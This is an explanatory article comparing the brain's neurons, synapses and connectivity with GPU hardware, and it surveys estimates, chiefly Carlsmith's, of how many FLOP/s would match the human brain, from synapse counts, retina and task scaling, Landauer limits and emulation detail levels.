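# Comparing the brain's connectivity with silicon hardware: what neuron counts, synapse counts and connectomes show

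## What is being compared when a brain is set beside a chip

People have compared brains with computing machines for about as long as electronic computers have existed. In 1943 the neuroscientists Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could carry out simple calculations with true and false statements. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces today's artificial neural networks back to that description. Later, the forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power to predict when machines would match it.

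Some standard comparisons of brains and chips count parts or convert the counts into operations per second. Others compare the shape of the wiring, or treat a connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of contacts per connection) as if it were a circuit diagram. All of them equate a biological quantity with an electronic one, so this section starts with what the parts on each side do.

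### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites receive incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries the outgoing signal. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep ion concentrations inside and outside the cell unequal, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals another. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers represent the expected size of that push with one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with past activity in both neurons, and neuroscientists think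 much of learning consists of such changes.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collects estimates of the human brain's neuron and synapse counts. The study usually cited for the neuron count found 86.1 billion, give or take 8.1 billion, in the adult male brain, along with roughly as many cells of other kinds. The synapse count is much less certain. A standard textbook gives 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

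Firing rates, the average number of spikes a neuron sends per second, are lower than many older estimates. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, but Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy and the brain has only about 20 watts. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review from Argonne National Laboratory, uses a mean of 0.7 spikes per second and about 6,000 synapses per neuron. With those figures, an average neuron receives about 4,200 inputs per second and fires once every 1.4 seconds.

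Spikes and synapses also carry only part of the brain's signaling, and a synapse count leaves out the rest. Neurons release chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding tissue and affect whole groups of cells, some pairs of neurons exchange current directly, and the non-neuronal cells called glia may take part in the processing.

### Transistors, clocks and memory

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Groups of transistors form logic gates, groups of gates form arithmetic units, and a processor core joins arithmetic units to the circuitry that feeds them instructions. Memory cells hold the numbers. A clock, a regular electrical pulse, synchronizes these parts and ticks a billion times a second or more in a modern processor. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, is the type of chip that runs most large AI models. It has thousands of simple arithmetic units on one device, next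 to fast memory. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* calculates a GPU's arithmetic speed by multiplying the number of cores by the clock speed and the number of operations each core performs per tick, but notes that most scientific programs spend their time waiting for memory.

NVIDIA's Rubin, a current GPU, can represent the silicon side of the comparison. In its 2026 account of the design, NVIDIA lists 336 billion transistors, 224 processor blocks and 288 gigabytes of memory. The processor can read from or write to that memory at a peak rate, called the memory bandwidth, of 22 terabytes per second. Its peak arithmetic rate is 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two floating-point numbers (numbers stored as a set of digits and an exponent).

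That headline rate applies only to four-bit numbers. NVIDIA's specification for a data centre with 40,000 Rubins works out at about 4 petaflops per chip for 16-bit numbers. For 32-bit numbers in the chip's general-purpose vector units, NVIDIA's comparison tables give 0.13 petaflops. The chip's rate therefore varies almost four-hundredfold with the choice of precision. The same data centre draws 100 megawatts. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip with all overheads included, or as much power as 125 human brains use.

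### Why the parts do not match

A Rubin has nearly four transistors for every neuron in a human brain. Nothing follows from that ratio.

*The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (Shainline, 2018) puts the fan-out of ordinary silicon circuits, the number of inputs that one output can drive directly, at around ten. A human neuron connects to thousands of others. Designers could add more wires to a chip, but each one adds electrical resistance and capacitance, so the circuit responds more slowly and needs more current. Neurons also don't behave much like switches. Their dendrites combine inputs in nonlinear ways, and the rate or timing of their spikes can carry a graded quantity. The science historian Matthew Cobb gave Quanta Magazine the example of a single maggot neuron that has 130 inputs and 200 outputs and fires more the further the maggot's body stretches.

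Silicon hardware is much faster than neurons. Neurons can fire at most around a thousand times a second, and they signal with ions, which move about 100,000 times more slowly than electrons in silicon, according to *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural computing. A spike lasts about a millisecond, while a digital pulse lasts less than a nanosecond.

Brains and chips also differ in where they store and use weights. A synapse stores a weight and applies it in the same place, whereas a wire stores nothing. To do the work of one synapse, a GPU reads a number from memory (a parameter, which training adjusts), sends it along shared lines and multiplies it at the far end. Olin-Ammentorp draws the same contrast between synapses, which stay in place, and digital weights, which move. An older NVIDIA chip, the H100, has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 50 megabytes of the shared cache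 close to the arithmetic, so it must continually read the weights of any large model from main memory. This is slow compared with the speed of the chip's transistors. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis gives tens of nanoseconds for a main-memory cell and less than one for a transistor. Even at peak bandwidth, a Rubin needs about 13 milliseconds to read its full memory once.

A brain avoids that delay because every synapse is in place when a spike arrives. The tradeoff is that nobody can copy its synapses exactly and transfer them elsewhere, as engineers can with digital weights.

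### Physical wiring and logical network

Even if silicon outputs can drive only about ten inputs, GPUs can run networks in which each unit takes input from thousands of others, because the simulated network's connections do not exist as wires.

Consider a network of four units, A, B, C and D, in which each unit receives a signal from each of the other three. That makes twelve connections. A direct construction would need twelve wires, each with a device on it to set its strength. Now suppose that the only hardware is a memory and one arithmetic unit that can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The memory holds the twelve weights and the current activity of the four units. To update A, the machine computes

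$$A_{\text{new}} = f(w_{AB}B + w_{AC}C + w_{AD}D)$$

where $w_{AB}$ is the weight of the connection from B to A, and $f$ is a simple function that turns the total into an activity level. This takes three multiply-and-add steps. The machine stores the result in a spare slot, so that B, C and D still see the old value of A, and then repeats the procedure for each of them. After twelve steps it replaces the old activities with the new ones, and the whole network has moved forward by one moment.

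No wire ran from B to A. The same short path between memory and arithmetic served as all twelve connections, one after another. Engineers call it time-multiplexing when one physical wire or arithmetic unit is used in turn for many connections of a simulated network. The physical wiring is the set of wires in the device, and the logical network is the pattern of connections that its program computes. A programmer can delete the connection from B to A by setting $w_{AB}$ to zero, without changing the hardware.

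The method lets one circuit stand in for many because silicon is so fast. A fully connected network of 1,000 units has 999,000 connections. A single arithmetic unit that processed one connection per tick of a one-gigahertz clock would get through them in about a millisecond, roughly the duration of a spike, provided that the memory could keep up. In *A neuromorphic hardware architecture using the Neural Engineering Framework for pattern recognition*, Wang, Thakur and colleagues (2015) calculated that one physical neuron circuit on a real programmable chip running at 266 megahertz could stand in for 2¹⁸ neurons (about 262,000), updating each roughly once a millisecond. In the smaller system they built, each physical circuit simulated 64 neurons, and 128 such groups made a layer of 8,192. The system recognised handwritten digits with 96.55% accuracy.

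Time-multiplexed chips were limited by storage, because each neuron's values must be fetched from memory when its turn comes, and the fast memory on such chips ran to tens of megabytes at most. Sharing wires also causes delays. Even many neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons and keep memory beside computation, give each neuron an address and send spikes over common lines. Spikes that need the same line at once must queue, and Shainline points out that the delay grows with the number of neurons and their firing rates. He concludes that very large brain-like systems should communicate by light. That is a conjecture about future machines, but the delay he describes already occurs in present ones.

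In a brain, the physical wiring and the logical network are very nearly the same thing. Each axon belongs to one neuron and each synapse to one pair of neurons, so a different network would require different tissue. Diffusing chemicals are an exception, since they act on cells without a dedicated contact. In a GPU, the wiring is separate from the network, so the same chip can run an image classifier and then a language model without any change to its wiring. Comparing a connectome with a chip's layout therefore means comparing a network with a machine for running networks. The layout affects the chip's speed and energy use, and the contrast between flat chips and three-dimensional brains is relevant to both. Finding out what the chip is computing requires looking at the program and its weights.

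### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

Carlsmith compares asking how many FLOP/s are equivalent to a brain with asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Bricks can make a bridge, but the question has no answer until somebody explains what the number is for. He identifies four things people might mean when they ask about the brain.

- The FLOP/s that a machine needs for the same task performance, by any method at all. Only inputs and outputs count.
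- The FLOP/s that it needs to perform the tasks in a brain-like way. The answer then depends on how close the likeness has to be, and a model of every molecule costs vastly more than a model of every spike.
- The FLOP/s needed by a system that training or engineering could realistically find. A very economical program might exist that nobody would ever discover.
- A rating by analogy with engineered computers, as though the brain had a specification sheet. Carlsmith suspects that this either reduces to task performance or brain-likeness, or raises new questions of its own.

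Researchers who want to copy brains make a related distinction between matching a brain's performance and matching how the brain achieves it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal workings, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was not there.

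People still use the brain as a unit of computing without agreeing on what the unit means. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing capacity of whole civilisations, sets one "brain-equivalent" at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It acknowledges that published estimates vary by a factor of a hundred, and says the unit is a convenience that does not imply this much digital computing would reproduce a mind. By this measure, one Rubin equals five brains in four-bit arithmetic and less than half a brain in 16-bit arithmetic.

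Carlsmith's aim is narrower than finding an equivalent. He estimates how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. Suppose a town wants a bridge across its river, and the only such bridge in existence is made of 100,000 bricks. The builders know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Estimates drawn from the brain, including the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that Carlsmith finds plausible, are limited in the same way. A sound estimate gives an amount of computing that is enough without establishing the minimum, so a machine that falls short of it may still be able to perform the task.

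Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisers Carlsmith consulted, suggested a possible exception. He expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also use most of its resources. The amount of computing the brain does would then be close to the minimum those tasks require. Carlsmith reports the suggestion without investigating it, so it cannot yet support a claim that machines need as much computing as brains do.

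Arithmetic speed is "enough" only with the right software, which may be very hard to create, and with sufficient memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy. A Rubin's arithmetic speed falls inside Carlsmith's range, but its memory would hold only 576 billion four-bit weights if it held nothing else. Even the lowest count of human synapses is more than 170 times that number.

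## Turning synapse counts into operations per second

The usual way to get from brain anatomy to a computing rate is to multiply three numbers:

$$\text{FLOP/s} = N \times r \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of synapses, $r$ is the average firing rate in spikes per second, and $c$ is the number of FLOP a computer needs to reproduce what one spike does at one synapse. A spike travels to all of a neuron's outgoing synapses, so the average firing rate of neurons also serves as the average rate at which spikes arrive at a synapse. $N \times r$ is therefore the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second. $N$ and $r$ are biological quantities that better instruments could measure precisely, but $c$ depends on how much of what happens at a synapse matters to the brain's performance, which neuroscientists don't know.

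Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, and his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s comes from it.

### Working through the formula

The low and high rows below use the ends of Carlsmith's ranges. The middle row takes the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Case | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Middle | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 10 | about 10¹⁵ |
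| High | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one. The synapse count and the firing rate each account for a factor of ten, and the conversion factor, which nobody has measured, accounts for a factor of a hundred.

One FLOP per spike might be enough, because a computer can represent a spike's effect on the receiving neuron by adding the synaptic weight to a running total. Artificial neural networks use two operations because they multiply each weight by an activity level before adding. A spike either happens or doesn't, so it requires no multiplication, and an activity level in an artificial network corresponds to a firing rate that takes several spikes to convey. The addition also doesn't need to be very precise. Estimates of how much information a synapse's strength can hold range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit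 arithmetic would be enough.

The figure of 100 has weaker support. Sarpeshkar (2010) budgeted 40 FLOP to account for how the flow of ions at a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds after a spike. Carlsmith isn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, but he thinks the timing could matter, so his 100 includes those 40 FLOP, and more than half of it is a margin for anything else he may have missed.

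Carlsmith's energy argument for a low firing rate draws on Lennie (2003), which calculated the energy a spike uses and estimated that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average 0.16 spikes per second. With assumptions that all tended to understate the energy per spike, the estimate rose only to 0.94. At 1.8 spikes per second, neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to find active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so seldom that recordings may miss them. Even so, the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second. If the true average is 10, his high case becomes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

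Besides its three inputs, the formula depends on a choice to count FLOP for a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often once a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one FLOP per update, that comes to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In the low case, this is 10,000 times as much computing for the same brain activity. Finer time steps would take even more computing, and some circuits are very precise. Neurons in an owl's auditory system, for example, respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Carlsmith counts spikes because a synapse with a constant weight needs no computation between them. That seems right for signalling but less obviously right for learning, where something in the synapse may be changing all the time.

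Besides the operations for synapses, a full estimate must include those needed to work out when each neuron fires, change the weights as the brain learns, and represent the brain's other signals.

For firing, Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One very detailed model of computation in dendrites, however, would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s. For learning, he allows up to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, which are mostly slower than spikes, less precisely aimed or less common. Glial cells are one source of these signals, and by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

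The separate budgets have nearly the same range, but their agreement is not evidence for that range, because Carlsmith did not work them out independently. He explains that he started from one FLOP per spike and noticed that a margin of one or two orders of magnitude would cover the other items too.

Newer measurements of firing rates and synapse counts can narrow the range, but they don't reduce the uncertainty in $c$. For 86 billion neurons, Olin-Ammentorp's figures of 0.7 spikes per second and 6,000 synapses per neuron give 3.6 × 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. If $c$ is between 1 and 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, the total is between 3.6 × 10¹⁴ and 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

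### Why the earlier estimates agree

People had used versions of this formula for three decades before Carlsmith. He quotes estimates by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the chip designer Carver Mead (1990), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), Ray Kurzweil (1999) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), among others.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes or cycles per second | Units per event | Published result, per second |
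|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10¹⁶ |
| Mead | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 1 "complex operation" | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10¹⁵ |

The inputs give reason to doubt the apparent agreement among the five results, three of which fall within a factor of two of 10¹⁶. Merkle's and Kurzweil's synapse counts differ tenfold, and their rates per synapse differ twentyfold in the opposite direction, so the differences partly cancel. Mead's inputs multiply to 10¹⁷, ten times the figure he printed. All the estimates except Tegmark's assume rates that the energy evidence makes doubtful. If every estimate used one spike per second and one operation per spike, the results would equal the synapse counts, which range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶.

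Estimates also use different units, and the choice between synapse operations, bits and FLOPs can change the answer a good deal. Robert Freitas (1996) multiplied 10¹⁰ neurons by 1,000 synapses and 10 spikes per second to get 10¹⁴ bits per second. He then divided by 64, the number of bits in a supercomputer's word, which gave about one teraflop, or 10¹² FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's main point about these estimates is that they all assume a spike through a synapse is the basic unit of the brain's computing and equals a small, fixed number of operations. If that assumption is wrong, all the estimates are wrong, so five that agree are little stronger evidence than one.

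Carlsmith tests how badly the approach could fail by applying it to the V100, an older NVIDIA GPU whose performance is known. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because one useful multiplication takes thousands of transistors switching together. Enthusiasts found a similar gap when they simulated the 6502, a simple early microprocessor, transistor by transistor. The original ran at about one megahertz, while the simulation ran at one kilohertz on a computer with a clock speed of about one gigahertz.

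Synapses may not resemble transistors in this respect, but there is some evidence that a computer could summarise the work of groups of neurons with less computation. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) describe local networks of thousands of neurons whose activity varies along only about ten independent dimensions. Brains may use many noisy cells to represent one quantity reliably, which a digital computer doesn't need to do. The estimate could also be too low, if a count of spikes misses important processes inside the cell. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower number more persuasive than those for a higher one, but notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

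### Starting from tasks

An estimate that does not depend on synapse counts would be more useful than another version of the formula. One way to make one is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, work out how much computing the job takes, and scale up to the whole brain.

Moravec did this with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that each fibre reports on edges or motion in one small patch of the visual field, and from his work on robot vision he put the cost of detecting an edge or a movement at about 100 calculations. People stop seeing separate frames at around ten per second, so he allowed ten detections per second:

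$$10^6 \text{ fibres} \times 100 \text{ calculations} \times 10 \text{ per second} = 10^9 \text{ calculations per second}$$

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Both steps are open to challenge. The retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to a huge range of light levels. Anders Sandberg, a brain emulation researcher, preferred to scale by the number of neurons rather than by weight, since tissue differs from place to place. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and that evolution has probably fitted more computing into the retina than into the same amount of average brain tissue. Carlsmith tries several ways of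 scaling, with factors from a thousand to a million, which turn Moravec's retina figure into 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain.

Newer models of the retina give much larger numbers. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of the cells that form the optic nerve, using salamander retinas in one study and primate retinas in another. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ for a retina with a million of these cells. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Together with the earlier estimates, whole-brain figures based on the retina now differ by up to a factor of a hundred million. Carlsmith treats the newer result as weak evidence for a high requirement. The designers chose the size of the networks, and nobody has shown that a much smaller one would fail.

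The engineer Eric Drexler compared complete tasks instead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he took AI systems that performed a narrow task at roughly human level and divided their computing by the fraction of the brain that he thought the task occupied. A speech recognition system needed about 10⁹ FLOP/s. If recognising speech takes at least 0.1% of the brain's activity, then the whole brain corresponds to at most

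$$\frac{10^9}{0.001} = 10^{12} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

A translation system needed about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If translation uses an assumed 1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain's capacity is equivalent to about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's basic capacity.

These calculations use solid FLOP counts but unreliable fractions, and Carlsmith had the same problem when he applied the method to vision. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. But the visual cortex does much more than classify objects. Its cells also respond to an animal's own movements and fill in missing parts of a moving pattern. Carlsmith had to guess what share of its capacity goes to classification and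 how much larger the classifier would have to be to match human vision fully. His guesses, which he calls very made-up, put the brain anywhere from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. To show why the share is hard to estimate, he asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question to which even a cautious answer such as "at least a millionth" may be meaningless.

These task-based estimates are some evidence that the synapse-based range isn't much too low, because they could have come out far above it and mostly didn't. They are too imprecise to narrow the range.

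### A ceiling from physics

The brain's power supply suggests a limit from the other side. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, gives the least energy that a computer must release when it erases information. A stored bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total disorder fall, so the computer must push at least as much disorder into its surroundings, and it does this by releasing heat. The minimum for one bit is

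$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings on the absolute scale. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, $E$ is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

Ordinary arithmetic erases information. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, it cannot recover the original numbers. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and keeps one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform at most about 10²¹ of these operations per second. Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. By one estimate, an efficient digital circuit erases about 512 bits when it multiplies two 8-bit numbers, which would lower the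 limit to about 10¹⁹ operations per second.

This would settle the matter if the brain worked by ordinary arithmetic, but it may not. A computation that keeps enough information to run backwards need not erase anything, and in theory almost any computation can be done this way without much extra time or memory. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with his bridge analogy. Suppose that every brick needs a pound of mortar, and that the old bridge contains 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but if it is steel, the amount of mortar tells us very little about how many bricks would do the same job.

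The better argument for a ceiling is that neurons are very wasteful by Landauer's standard. A computer that gained much from reversible operations would have to lose almost no energy at each step, but a single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times $kT$. Dividing 20 watts among 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second leaves 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each, nearly 70 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. Several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith that the FLOP/s needed to match the brain must be well below the Landauer figure, but Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought it possible that some nearly reversible processes play a part in the brain's computing.

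### How the level of detail changes the answer

All of these methods estimate the computation needed to do the brain's tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, instead estimated what reproducing the brain itself would require. They multiplied the number of parts in a model by the FLOP needed to update each part and by the number of updates per second, and repeated this for models of increasing detail.

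| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections between groups | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical behaviour within cells | 10¹⁵ compartments with 10 variables each | 10²² |
| Chemistry of metabolism | 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins | 1,000 proteins and other substances per compartment | 10²⁶ |
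| Locations and states of protein complexes | 10²¹ quantities | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ |

For single molecules, the calculation is 10²⁵ molecules × 1,000 FLOP × 10¹⁵ updates per second, or 10⁴³ FLOP per second. This figure mostly reflects how many molecules there are and how fast they move, and it would be almost as large for an equal mass of liver.

The row for spiking neurons shows how much the estimate depends on how often synapses are assumed to be updated. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. (Carlsmith points out that their own total is wrong.) If each synapse in the same brain were updated only when a spike arrived, once a second, still at 10 FLOP per update, the total would be 10¹⁶.

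An informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to *Whole Brain Emulation* put the level of detail needed for an emulation between spiking neurons and metabolism, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Attendees were mostly interested in emulation already, so the poll is a poor guide to opinion in neuroscience. It also concerned a more demanding goal than matching the brain's performance on tasks such as translation, which doesn't require simulating metabolism.

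A published range can therefore be very wide without anyone disagreeing about the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a short survey by a forecasting research group, gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. This includes the group's own estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, converted from the brain's communication rate. Sandberg and Bostrom attribute the top figure to a 2006 work by Jack Tuszynski, who counted possible switching events in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Carlsmith lists the same work at 10²¹. AI Impacts warns that it has not checked the estimates it collects and that some do not look credible even at a glance.

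### Carlsmith's conclusion

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, Carlsmith's (2020) overall view is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer with suitable software to match the human brain's performance. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10%. The 10²¹ figure is close to the Landauer ceiling for 8-bit operations.

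These are one person's degrees of belief. Carlsmith trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts, but he did not try to make them a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who expect low compute requirements. He found that experts' views often follow from where they place the burden of proof. Some start with a simple model and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be ignored. Because so little is known about what most brain circuits do, neither side can easily persuade the other.

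Both probabilities also assume that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it can use, which is a large assumption. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ synapses. That comes to 8,000 terabytes, which would fill the main memory of nearly 28,000 Rubin GPUs.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses a brain-equivalent ten times Carlsmith's central figure. The paper uses this unit for convenience, so the larger number is not evidence that matching the brain takes more computing power than Carlsmith estimated.

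### One FLOP per synapse per second, or a thousand

Researchers still disagree about $c$. In one exchange, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, put the requirement at about 1 FLOP per synapse per second, while David Dalrymple (davidad), a computer scientist and one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, put it at about 1,000. Both take the number of synapses to be about 10¹⁴.

Their unit combines the firing rate with the number of operations per spike. In that unit, Carlsmith's range runs from 0.1 (0.1 spikes per second at 1 FLOP each) to 100 (1 spike per second at 100 FLOP each). Byrnes's estimate is near the middle of this range, and Dalrymple's is ten times its upper end.

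The figure of 1 follows from the simplest version of the formula: about one spike per second, and one addition for each. Dalrymple does not really dispute this as an account of signalling. He says that his own number would be much lower if the brain only had to use what it had already learned. His higher figure comes from what he thinks happens inside cells as they learn. Whether a synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on the order and timing of spikes on a scale of about ten milliseconds, and the chemistry that governs the change may involve many interacting substances. He pictures about ten quantities in each small compartment of a neuron, all affecting one another and changing about a hundred times a second. Even at one operation per quantity per update, that makes

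$$10 \times 100 = 1{,}000 \text{ FLOP per second}$$

A common reply is that this chemistry is too slow to matter, because a person can recognise a face in a fraction of a second, before most of the chemistry has had any effect. Dalrymple accepts this for recognising a face but not for learning one, because learning has no such time limit.

Carlsmith gives several reasons for a lower estimate of the compute needed for learning. Lasting changes to synapses are rare compared with spikes. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny outgrowths that carry many synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. The learning rules that modellers use also need little compute. Simple rules that adjust a synapse according to the activity on either side of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a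 network, because it sends a correction backwards through the same connections. Signalling also appears to use more than half of the energy in the cortex, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else.

These points don't fully answer Dalrymple's argument. Carlsmith himself notes that a synapse's strength may change rarely while the hidden quantities that determine the change are updated constantly. The learning rules that need little computation are the ones modellers have tried, and no one knows whether the brain uses them. Energy use is also an uncertain guide, because a chemical reaction that takes very little of a cell's energy can take a lot of computation to simulate. But Dalrymple's ten quantities and hundred updates are a guess about what matters. A cell's chemistry can be as busy as he describes and still have a simple overall effect on learning, just as thousands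 of switching transistors can perform a single multiplication.

The gap matters most for the compute needed to create a capable system. The two men's comparison covers 3 × 10⁸ seconds, a little under ten years. Over that time, 10¹⁴ synapses use 3 × 10²² FLOP at 1 FLOP per second each, and 3 × 10²⁵ at 1,000. If most of the difference is due to learning, a machine that only had to apply finished skills could avoid much of the extra compute, but a machine that had to match everything a brain does could not, because brains also learn new skills.

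Carlsmith says he would raise his figure if someone showed that simple learning rules fail at something brains can do, and that a more complex rule, one that real synapses could plausibly follow, succeeds. The nearest example he found is a model by Benna and Fusi (2016), which gives each synapse several linked quantities that change at different speeds, so that new learning is less likely to wipe out old memories. He very roughly estimates that running it takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as running a model with one number per synapse. In one test, adding 30 such quantities to every synapse of an artificial network at most doubled its running time.

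## How much computing one neuron or synapse does

Converting a count of neurons or synapses into a computing rate requires an assumption about how much computing each one does. Most estimates rely on the point neuron, a model in which a cell adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In that model, dendrites only carry signals from the synapses to the cell body. If dendrites also compute, the estimates may be too low.

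### Computing in the dendrites

*Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews evidence that the dendrites of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, actively shape the signals they carry, rather than acting as passive cables as neuroscientists once thought. These cells have short basal dendrites around the cell body and a long apical dendrite that branches far from it. Channels in the dendrites' membranes can produce local electrical events, called dendritic spikes, that exceed the sum of the inputs that triggered them.

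One type of dendritic spike depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel found at excitatory synapses. The channel passes current only if the chemical messenger glutamate has bound to it and the voltage around it is already high enough to push out a magnesium ion that blocks the pore. One active synapse may not raise the voltage enough, but several neighbouring synapses active within tens of milliseconds of each other can. That stretch of branch then stays at a raised voltage for 50 to 100 milliseconds. The event spreads only about 30 micrometres, so ten inputs can have a much larger effect if they arrive together on one branch than if they are scattered over the dendritic tree.

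Sodium channels produce brief, local events, while calcium channels in the apical dendrite produce wider, longer ones that can make the cell body fire a burst of spikes.

A simple way to include all this is to treat the neuron as a two-layer network. Each branch adds up its own inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function, and the cell body does the same with the branches' outputs. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) traces this model to work by Poirazi and Mel in 2003. According to Carlsmith, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in the output of a detailed simulated pyramidal neuron, compared with 82% for a single-layer network.

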